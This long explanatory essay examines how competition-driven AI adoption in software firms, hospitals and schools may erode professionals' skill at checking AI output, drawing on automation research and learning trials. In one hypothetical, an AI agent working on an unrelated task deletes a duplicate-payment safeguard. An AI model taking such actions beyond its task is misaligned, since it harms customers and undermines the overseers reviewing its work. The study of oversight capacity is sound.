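# Competitive pressure to adopt AI and professionals' ability to check its work

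## Why a human check depends on practice

Hospitals, software firms, engineering offices and schools use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that trained people used to do, and they commonly promise that a qualified person will check the result. This arrangement, in which a person reviews or approves an AI system's output before it takes effect, is usually called a *human in the loop*. The check depends on that person's ability to find mistakes, which people mostly acquire and keep by doing the work that the AI now does. An organisation hurrying to keep up with its rivals may hand that work over before anyone has asked which skills its reviewers need to keep.

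A programmer at an online payments company might read and approve dozens of software changes a day, most of them written by an AI system and all of them checked for faults by an automated scanner. If one change resends a payment request whenever the bank is slow to answer, without checking whether the first request succeeded, some customers will pay twice. If the scanner misses this fault, the programmer is the only safeguard left.

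Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, start from a similar case. An organisation's reviewers rely on an automated checker that works well until it becomes unavailable or the software changes in a way the checker cannot handle. Company policy says that experienced staff will then review the changes. Gan and Gan ask what establishes that those staff can still recognise the errors, and they point out that a process diagram with reviewers in it does not establish this.

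The phrase "human in the loop" has several meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace one to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm, and another to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions. In machine learning, the person supplies feedback for further training. A firm that tells customers a professional has checked the AI's work is promising the kind of oversight meant in aviation, which laws such as the European Union's AI Act also require.

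For the payment company to keep its human check, the programmer has to know how payment software goes wrong, know the current state of this software, and read the change itself instead of the scanner's result. The programmer also needs time and the authority to reject the change. Knowing how things go wrong is the core of *checking skill*, a person's ability to find a given kind of error without help from the AI under review. This skill varies by kind of error, so a programmer may be quick to spot untidy code but very bad at spotting double charges. The natural way to gauge it is *unaided performance*, how well the person does the task with the AI switched off.

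### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this skill is fragile. It deals with chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument begins with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator must watch the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone who can.

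Taking over from an automated system requires skills that come from doing the job. An experienced operator who moves a process to a new level makes few adjustments, and the process settles smoothly, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Operators lose their fine timing without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated system may have become a novice. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Bainbridge gave the example of a school subject that readers had passed an exam in and then ignored. She argued that classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice because operators develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing whether it works.

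The operator also needs an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. Operators also step in, almost by definition, when something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than average even though they now have less than they used to.

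Bainbridge gave two reasons why an operator cannot simply watch an automated system and raise the alarm. First, experiments on vigilance showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a written log helps little, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. The second and more serious problem is that the company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator. The operator cannot recheck its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them.

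The first automated plants had former manual operators monitoring them and were, Bainbridge wrote, "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest spending on operator training. Some operators seem to have recognised the problem themselves. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

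Bainbridge's paper draws on existing studies and includes no experiment that tests its whole chain of reasoning. Not all of it applies to someone reviewing code or a medical report. Losing fine timing matters little to someone whose work is reading, and Bainbridge granted that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A programmer with an hour to review the payment change is in a much better position than an operator with ninety seconds. Her point about knowledge still fully applies, though, and the volume of work to review can bring back time pressure. Mitchell and colleagues, who apply her argument to AI agents (systems that carry out many steps with little human direction), note that agents produce actions and output faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that people who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention to what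 they approve.

### Four ways to miss the same error

Suppose the programmer approves the faulty payment change. At least four different histories could lie behind that one click.

*Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of practice. In this version, the programmer wrote payment code by hand for years and once spent a weekend tracing a double charge. Since then, the AI has written the payment code, and the programmer no longer thinks to ask, "What happens if the first request did go through?"

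*Never-skilling* means that a learner fails to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Here the programmer joined the company after it adopted AI and has never had to trace a double charge, so they have no such skill to lose.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, whether or not one's skill is intact. This programmer would have found the fault in a minute on a blank screen, but the scanner showed no warning and the change looked finished. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on this tendency and concluded that it affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

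Loss of *situation awareness* means that a person no longer perceives and understands the current state of what they are supposed to oversee. Suppose this programmer is skilled, careful and suspicious of scanners. Last week an AI agent working on another task deleted the safeguard that discarded duplicate payments later in the process. The programmer approved that deletion among many other changes but still believes the safeguard is there. The new code would be harmless if the safeguard still existed.

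Writers on medical training also describe *mis-skilling*, in which a person absorbs wrong or biased AI output into their own later reasoning (Greengrass, 2026, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*). A programmer who has seen the AI resend payments this way a hundred times may take it for the correct method. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, stress that such flawed competence looks like real learning. It is harder to detect than a missing skill because the person has an answer and is confident in it.

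These histories call for different remedies. Practice might restore a faded skill but would do little for someone who defers to the scanner out of habit, and a briefing on recent changes would help only the programmer whose knowledge is out of date. So it matters which problem an organisation has, and it cannot tell from a missed error. Testing the same people with the AI right, with the AI wrong and with the AI off comes much closer to identifying the problem.

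| Cause of the missed error | AI right | AI wrong | AI off | What else to look at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Good | Poor | Poor | The same person's earlier unaided score was higher |
| Never-skilling | Good | Poor | Poor | No earlier score was higher, but people who trained without AI do better |
| Automation bias | Good | Poor | Good | Size of the gap between "AI wrong" and "AI off" |
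| Lost situation awareness | Good | Poor | Good on a self-contained test, poor on live work | The score recovers once the person has time to catch up |

Every row of the table has the same result under "AI right," the condition that describes most working days. Greengrass similarly argues that doctors' performance with assistance is not a reliable sign of what they have learned, so a loss of ability can stay hidden as long as the assistance is available and correct. Testing people only with wrong AI output doesn't show why they do badly, since everyone in the table does badly on that test. The "AI off" condition distinguishes lost skill from deference, and a record of scores over several years distinguishes lost skill from skill that never formed.

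Real people will not fit neatly into one row. Someone whose knowledge has faded has less basis for questioning the machine's verdict and will probably defer to it more. An unaided score can also drop for reasons unrelated to skill, such as people trying less hard in an exercise or the test cases being harder than last year's. Natural errors are often too rare to measure anything with, so testers can plant known errors, called *seeded errors*, in otherwise sound work. They then need to record both the *detection rate* (the share of real errors a checker catches) and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of sound cases the checker wrongly flags) because, as Gan and Gan observe, the detection rate alone would make a reviewer who rejected everything look perfect. Both rates are also noisy. In Gan and Gan's worked example, which uses signal detection theory, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases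 is too small to detect a single period's loss of skill.

### Which skills fade fastest

Psychologists have long studied this kind of forgetting, mostly without considering the role of machines. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped doing it, and took a test later. Losses ranged from almost nothing just after training to more than one standard deviation after a year without use. A loss of one standard deviation takes an average performer down to a level that about five-sixths of the group exceeded right after training.

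The loss varied considerably with the kind of task. It averaged 1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, and 0.75 for physical ones. It was 1.00 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.32 when they scored speed. Open-ended tasks also suffered more than fixed sequences of steps (1.04 against 0.71), although Arthur and colleagues had predicted the reverse. Checking an AI's work is cognitive and open-ended, and what counts is accuracy, so it falls in the category with the larger loss in all three comparisons. The gap between speed and accuracy also suggests that a reviewer whose skill has faded could work about as fast as before while missing more errors.

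It is less clear how much of this applies to a working reviewer. Laboratory studies supplied 88 percent of the results, and the comparisons between task types pool short and long gaps. More importantly, Arthur and colleagues looked only at complete disuse and left out studies in which people rehearsed the task mentally during the gap. A programmer who reads AI-written code all day is still working with code. This research doesn't show whether that is enough practice to slow the loss, or whether it exercises reading while diagnostic skill declines.

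Later reviews agree that unused skills fade, but not on how regularly. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which drew on 1,344 results from 457 reports, estimated that people lost half their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and in speed after about thirteen. It covered only skills with a physical component, so these times do not apply directly to reading a scan or a contract. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis limited to the kind of training workplaces use, found a milder average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relation between time without use and the amount lost. The evidence that skills fade is much stronger than the evidence on how fast, so it would be unwise to quote a number of months after which a doctor or an engineer can no longer check an AI.

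### The four-step argument

The worry about competition and human checking joins Bainbridge's argument to a claim about why organisations automate in the first place. It has four steps:

1. Competition speeds the adoption of AI.
2. Adoption removes practice.
3. Less practice weakens checking skill.
4. Weaker checking lets harmful errors through.

Any one of these steps could fail while the others hold, and evidence from different professions is relevant to different steps. The first step concerns *competitive pressure*, which is pressure to adopt AI because rivals have adopted it or may do so, rather than for its own benefits. If hospitals would buy the same systems just as quickly without rivals, any loss of skill would still be real, but competition would not have caused it. The reasons that software firms, hospitals and schools give for adopting AI are therefore relevant to whether competition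 is the cause.

Whether adopting AI removes practice depends partly on how people use it. A teacher who lets AI draft a lesson and then rebuilds it is still practising, and a learner who asks the AI to explain its answers may even gain practice. Studies of programmers who learn with an assistant test whether the skill forms at all, while tests of colonoscopy doctors with the AI switched off measure whether they have lost a skill they already had. Pilots, structural engineers and accountants worked with older kinds of automation for decades, long enough for the slow effects to show.

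The last step requires that a weakened reviewer miss an error the AI has made, and that every other safeguard, such as a second tool or a customer who complains about paying twice, also miss it or catch it too late. Automation bias could also explain this step, since it would let the same errors through even if nobody had lost any skill. Experiments that give doctors deliberately wrong advice measure how large an effect automation bias alone can have.

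## What pushes software firms, hospitals and schools to adopt AI

A company's reason for adopting AI can affect how it judges the tool afterwards. A company that wants better work will measure results and drop the tool where it doesn't help, while one that mainly wants to keep up with rivals may be content to measure how much employees use it. Several large employers of programmers have measured use, and the rules they set give some idea of why they moved so quickly.

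### Employers that count AI use

Meta, the owner of Facebook, turned AI adoption into a game in 2025, tracking which employees used the tools and encouraging them to use more. In 2026 it required engineers to work with AI and added their token use to the hundreds of measures in its performance system, according to 龙, in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. (Tokens are the fragments of text that AI models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token.)

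Chinese employers set similar rules. *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes an internet company in Shenzhen that required AI to generate more than 80 percent of each programmer's code and counted a lower share against the programmer in quarterly reviews. Alibaba and Meituan included AI measures in staff goals or reviews. The head of Xiaomi's language-model team said publicly that anyone on the team who held fewer than 100 AI conversations a day could resign. Outside China, the consultancy Accenture linked promotion to AI use, and Toby Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation".

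Employees soon learned to produce the numbers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that some Amazon employees set AI agents to work on meaningless tasks to climb Kirorank, an unofficial internal leaderboard that the company closed in May 2026. Programmers in Shenzhen posted screenshots to complain that the counting system had recorded their AI-written code as handwritten. 虎嗅网 also tells of staff who passed off their own plans as AI output to get them approved, and of an employee who deliberately left the AI's mistakes uncorrected for fear it would learn the job. That last story is a single anecdote, but it suggests that errors can get through even without lost skill or misplaced trust, when a reviewer sees them and has a reason to keep quiet.

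A usage target alone does not prove that an employer fears its rivals. People seldom change their working habits without a push, and a manager who is sure the tool helps might set a target to get them to try it. Amazon's guidance of October 2026 roughly follows this reasoning. Its author, the senior engineer Terk Terkowitz, called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity but said they still "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Under the guidance, managers should ask the lightest users on a team why they use AI so little, and check whether the heaviest users are producing correspondingly more.

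Some of the Chinese rules are harder to explain as encouragement. One company required its designers to generate more than 40 percent of their images with AI each month, which doubled their workload because they had to generate dozens of versions to find a usable one. An employer interested only in efficiency would have dropped that rule. According to 虎嗅网, some companies impose such rules to save on staff, but managers' fear of missing out on AI is a more common motive. Managers may also overrate the tools. In a 2025 survey of 1,600 managers and employees worldwide, 75 percent of company leaders thought the past year's use of AI had succeeded, compared with only 45 percent of employees.

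Technology companies that have spent heavily on AI tools also have a commercial motive, because they need to show that their own staff rely on the tools before they can sell them to anyone else. Many of the best-known mandates to use AI come from these companies, so those mandates are a poor guide to why a bank or an insurer adopts it.

Meta and Amazon have since stopped treating AI use as an achievement. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Meta told engineers in September 2026 that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". A spokesperson said that Meta had always judged people by their contributions, which some employees dispute. Amazon tells engineers in its guidance that work which doesn't benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing", and that they should document the reasons.

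Neither company has slowed its adoption of AI. Pearl (2026) reports in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* that when Meta dropped the measure, AI agents were already helping with 93 percent of its code changes, and the company was encouraging staff to use its own new agent platform. Terkowitz objected to computing bills and needless complexity. Lütke came closer to the problem of checking AI's work in September 2026, when he complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

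### How far rivals explain the hurry

Technology companies watch one another. TechSpot, a technology news site, describes a contest for bragging rights in which Google, Microsoft and Snap have all announced how much of their code AI generates. The finance chief of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its share at over 90 percent. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president had said in April 2026 that OpenAI's models wrote or co-wrote about as much of its code as Claude did of Anthropic's, which was then around 80 percent.

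These announcements are anecdotes, and they would look the same even if no company had adopted AI because of a competitor. When a better model comes out, every software firm can buy it on the same day at about the same price, so adoption rises everywhere at once, even among firms that ignore their competitors. Press reports and managers' recollections can't isolate the effect of competition. To do that, a researcher would need to compare similar firms whose competitors gained access to AI at different times, for reasons unrelated to the firms themselves.

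Companies tend to give other reasons when researchers ask. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) draws on three years of interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies in health care, insurance, finance, manufacturing and retail. The companies mostly wanted generative AI to clear tedious bottlenecks, let one person draw on knowledge that would otherwise take a team of specialists, and bring novices up to speed in months instead of years.

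A company can have any of these problems without facing a rival. But the answers explain where a company uses AI better than they explain when it started or how fast it moved. An insurer may have a real backlog of claims and still rush out an AI system because another insurer has just announced one. Companies also have some reason to make their decisions sound sensible when they talk to university researchers. Using AI to speed up novices carries a particular risk, because Armstrong and Shah warn that a worker can complete a task with generative AI and retain none of the knowledge involved, which is how never-skilling begins.

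In software, the benefits of AI are large enough to explain much of its adoption even without competition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In one case, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut a type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, used Anthropic's code figures to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with this inference, which assumes that a line of AI-written code is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025.

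Competition probably matters more for how companies use the productivity gain. A firm whose programmers work twice as fast could let them spend the spare time on careful review. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, which relays 2025 reporting by the *New York Times*, describes managers who instead raised expectations and shortened deadlines. Some teams of about a dozen lost half their members but still had to deliver the same amount of code, so each remaining engineer was responsible for twice as much. These accounts come from engineers at one company, and a monopolist might make the same cuts to save money.

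On this evidence, software firms adopted AI in large part because the tools are useful. Competition between firms is a plausible reason for the quotas and short deadlines, but the evidence for this is anecdotal.

### How much code there is to check

The firms that adopted AI earliest now have far more code awaiting review. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the number of code changes each engineer merged per day rose by 67 percent when the company's engineers adopted Claude Code, its coding agent. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

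In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). According to the filing, engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. The filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a bundle of changes, or state how much of the generated code goes into use without human editing. The jump from 8 to 45 may therefore partly reflect a change in what Anthropic counted.

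Anthropic is an extreme case because it builds the tool and has early access to each version, but the practice is spreading well beyond it. The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, and people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

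Suppose the programmer at the payments company spent an hour a day in 2024 checking 200 lines of code, or 18 seconds per line. If the amount of code grows by a factor *g* and review hours by a factor *h*, the time per line becomes 18 × *h* ÷ *g* seconds. The starting figures are invented, but the time per line changes by a factor of *h* ÷ *g* whatever they are.

| Code per engineer | Lines to check per day | Seconds per line with one hour of review | Seconds per line with eight hours of review |
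|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 level | 200 | 18 | 144 |
| 8 times as much | 1,600 | 2.25 | 18 |
| 45 times as much | 9,000 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

A programmer with eight times as much code to review could still spend 18 seconds on each line, as before, but only by reviewing all day and writing nothing. Reviewing 45 times as much code at that rate would take 45 hours a day. If the programmer still reviewed for only one hour a day, each of those lines would get 0.4 seconds, about long enough to read a word or two.

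Lines of code are a crude measure of productivity, and Anthropic thinks its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. The count is a better guide to how much code people have to review, although some lines, such as routine tests or renamed files, need only a glance. If an AI system writes thirty lines where a person would write ten, the count exaggerates how much it has done, but a reviewer still has to read all thirty.

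### What automated review changes

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change can go in. A tool like this lets people read only part of the code. In the example with 45 times as much code, a programmer can spend the old 18 seconds per line on about 2 percent of the code in an hour, or about 18 percent in a full day. If the automated reviewer selects the lines people read, no person sees the faults it misses, and the payment change that charges customers twice could go through.

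The tool also removes some faults before anyone reads the code. Anthropic ran its reviewer on old changes that had contained bugs and later caused incidents on its claude.ai website, and found that it would have stopped about one in three of those bugs. If faults increased in step with code, 45 would now appear for every one in 2024. A reviewer that catches a third would leave 30. To leave only one, it would have to catch 44 out of 45, or about 98 percent.

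This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic's engineers had already missed the bugs used in its test, and the bugs had caused problems, so they were likely harder to spot than ordinary ones. The reviewer may well catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. Faults per line may also be falling. Many of Anthropic's staff judged Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026, and the company expected it to be better within the year.

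As AI tools improve, people check their work less often, but checking does not get easier. The remaining faults are the ones missed by both the AI that wrote the code and the AI that reviewed it, so finding them will probably take more skill than ordinary review once did. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. A company under competitive pressure can quickly remove that bottleneck by having people review less.

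Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code, and others noticed that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions. At that time most still checked the AI's work closely, and more than half thought they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. By mid-2026 one employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing, which sounds like lost situation awareness.

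### Hospitals

Worry about losing skills is widespread in medicine too. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses in a US survey from June 2026 were worried that over-reliance on AI would erode their skills. The survey didn't measure whether skills had declined, but it suggests that health workers have adopted AI for reasons other than a belief that it is harmless.

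Some doctors adopt AI tools that their hospital didn't buy. OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, is free to doctors, and its maker announced in July 2025 that more than 40 percent of US physicians were using it daily. A doctor can start using it between two patients. Competition between hospitals has little to do with that decision, and the hospital may not know which of its doctors are no longer in the habit of working through questions unaided.

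Where hospitals do make the decision, their leaders talk about accuracy, cost and staffing. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports on a health conference in New York where Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, said he expected that AI might come to diagnose difficult cases much more accurately and at lower cost. A Harvard-led study had already found that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians in tests of diagnosis and emergency triage. A hospital would have good reason to want such a tool even if it had no nearby competitors.

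Theo Zanos, who heads health AI at Northwell Health, recalled a ten-year-old prediction that AI would soon displace radiologists and said that "today we are lacking radiologists more than ever". A shortage gives a hospital a reason to adopt AI even if its rivals don't, since scans pile up either way. It also makes it harder for radiologists to stay able to check the AI's work, because a department that bought AI for lack of radiologists is unlikely to have spare hours for them to practise reading scans without it.

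Zanos also gave the event's clearest statement of competitive pressure, saying, "A doctor that uses AI will replace a doctor that doesn't use AI". This competition between individual doctors could push them to use AI even if their hospital is in no hurry to adopt it.

The same leaders disagreed about how much the loss of skill matters. Poon said everyone is uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable, and asked which skills doctors need to retain. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, had once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong, but said that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer needed to. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes safeguards that some hospitals are adopting to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. The executives mentioned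 shortage and clinical benefit at least as readily as rivalry, though a few remarks at one conference can't establish what drives purchases across a whole health system.

### Schools

Teachers mostly hear about AI as a way to save time. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Walton Family Foundation, 60 percent of US public-school teachers had used an AI tool for their work during the previous school year, and weekly users estimated that it saved them nearly six hours a week. Such a saving would appeal to teachers who plan lessons and mark homework in the evening.

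Competition explains AI adoption less well in schools than in software firms. Most public schools draw pupils from the surrounding area, and few families would move a child because another school returns essays sooner. Fee-paying schools may feel more pressure to look modern. A teacher with thirty essays to mark by Monday has a reason to use AI regardless of what other schools do.

That is a problem for the first step of the four-step argument, but it doesn't prevent the loss of skill. Marking is one of the ways teachers find out what a class has misunderstood, and a teacher who stops marking loses that practice, whether they stopped because of competition from another school or to free up their weekend.

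## Programmers who learn with an AI assistant

Programmers learn how software fails largely by writing code that fails. Learners miss those failures when an assistant produces working code at the first attempt. Researchers can give the assistant to some learners and not others to test whether using it leaves them less able to recognise faults later.

### An hour with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such a trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, with 52 developers, 26 in each group. All used the programming language Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for *asynchronous* programming. Asynchronous code lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a bank.

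After a short warm-up without AI, the developers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The other fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone received written instructions and could search the web. One group also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Shen and Tamkin told all the developers to work as fast as possible. Immediately afterward, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

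Developers who used the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, against 67 percent for those who coded by hand, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average developer in the AI group did worse than roughly three-quarters of the hand coders. With only 52 participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

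Programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on a task that took the others about 25 minutes, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone with the assistant finished both programs, while four of the 26 hand coders ran out of time on the second. The hand coders scored higher at every level of experience, including among people who had programmed for seven years or more, who made up over half the sample. However, the groups are small once split by experience.

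In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to code without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to move to a platform that let them check screen recordings. An employer that wants to know how well its programmers work without AI would probably have to supervise the test too.

### What a reviewer needs to know

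The quiz tested understanding of Trio's concepts, code reading (working out what code does) and debugging (finding errors in code and their causes). It left out code writing because a developer can correct a syntax error with a quick search.

A reviewer needs to be able to both read code and debug it. In the payment example, a programmer who can read code will see that the change sends a request again if the bank is slow to answer. Debugging skill helps them think of the case in which the first request succeeded and only the reply was late. A programmer who could read code but not debug it might describe the change perfectly, miss that case, and approve it.

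The two groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had expected this, because both groups read plenty of code during the task but the hand coders ran into more errors. The median was three errors each for the hand coders and one for the AI group. Many errors were typing mistakes. Others, such as a warning that the program had created a task and never waited for it, are hard to fix without understanding how Trio works.

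This explanation is plausible but not proven. Shen and Tamkin didn't include the comparison between types of question in their preregistered plan, and each type had only a few questions. They also didn't control how many errors people encountered. A quiz about short pieces of code is only a rough stand-in for review, and a test with errors planted in the code would have come closer.

### Six ways to use the same assistant

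People in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin went through the screen recordings and sorted most of the group into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
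| Conceptual questions | Asked only about concepts, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Had the AI find and fix problems or confirm the code was right | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the people who coded without AI, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 33 percent. People who retyped the AI's code scored no better than people who pasted it, and those who kept sending their errors to the assistant were the slowest and scored the lowest.

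These figures show that someone can use an assistant heavily and still learn, but not that a delegator would have scored 69 percent by asking more questions, because people chose their own way of working. A developer who is curious about Trio, or already good at this kind of programming, may be more likely to ask about concepts and would probably have done well anyway. Anthropic itself says the analysis doesn't establish a causal link between the patterns and the scores.

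The top three patterns may not have fully preserved learning. The hand coders' average of 67 percent includes the scores of weak and incurious programmers. If the twelve hand coders most like the question-askers averaged 80 percent, the assistant would have lowered the scores of even its most careful users by about eleven points. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ways of working.

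### Giving up sooner

A larger set of experiments shows how much this kind of self-selection can matter. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people recruited online, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. One group worked with GPT-5 in a side panel, preloaded with the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems.

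In the first trial, people who had used the AI solved 57 percent of the final problems, compared with 74 percent in the control group. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with the AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The second trial used an unaided test at the start instead, which makes its estimate for fractions more trustworthy. The AI group solved 71 percent and the control group 77 percent, a smaller gap of 0.20 standard deviations. In reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76 percent and the control group 89 percent.

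People could also skip a problem, and since wrong answers carried no penalty, a skip meant they had given up. Former AI users skipped more often in the first fractions trial (20 percent versus 11 percent) and in reading (8 percent versus 1 percent). In the improved fractions trial the rates were 10 percent and 7 percent, a difference that may be due to chance. Persistence matters in review because the cause of a double charge can take days to trace. However, these participants earned a flat fee for about 15 minutes of work, and a programmer responsible for a payment system has far more reason to keep going.

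People in the second trial also reported how they had used the AI. Those who mainly took direct answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, much as in Shen and Tamkin's trial. But people who had the AI and chose not to use it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the control group. Neither of these last two groups got help from the AI, so the difference presumably reflects the kind of person who turns help down. It did not show up in the starting test, where the groups scored similarly on three easy problems. A similar hidden difference could account for part of the gap between question-askers and delegators among the Trio programmers.

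### From chat assistants to agents

Shen and Tamkin expected agents that edit code directly to do more harm than the chat assistant in their study, because composing questions requires some thought about the task.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game resembling tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that changed their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave at most five generic lines at a time, so they wrote most of the program themselves. The agent users finished faster and made more accurate games, but they then did much worse (by more than 0.80 standard deviations) on questions about their own code.

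The students saw only short extracts of their code while answering, and some questions asked only which elements the code contained, which a reviewer could look up. The agent users showed no clear deficit on the questions closest to a reviewer's work, which asked how the game would behave if a piece of code were different. They mostly lacked knowledge of one particular program, which is closer to a loss of situation awareness than to a loss of checking skill.

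Agent users who accepted changes file by file averaged 78 percent on the questions, compared with 62 percent for those who let changes through automatically, but even the more careful users scored below the chatbot group's average. Stronger and weaker students who used the agent handed in equally accurate games, although the stronger ones understood them better, so a manager who looked only at the finished work couldn't have told who understood it well enough to review it.

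### How developers check what agents write

Working developers have more experience than these students and more at stake. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of whom had programmed for at least seven years. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything, by listing actions it must never take, drafting plans with it, and dividing the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work and relied mainly on reviewing the result.

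Developers found that review tiring. Several said that they understood an agent's code less well than their own, and that after each correction they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed function names and the agent's summary of its changes.

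The double charge could get past all of these. "Retry if the bank does not respond" looks sensible in a plan, and a function's name wouldn't reveal the fault. The tests would pass unless someone had simulated a bank that takes the money and replies late. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. That might work well for software with clear requirements, but whoever writes the tests has to know how payments go wrong, so they need the same checking skill at an earlier stage.

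Developers also trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge its work. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". Another said of unfamiliar libraries, "I usually will have to trust the model". These developers were in much the same position as the people learning Trio, except that other people would depend on their code.

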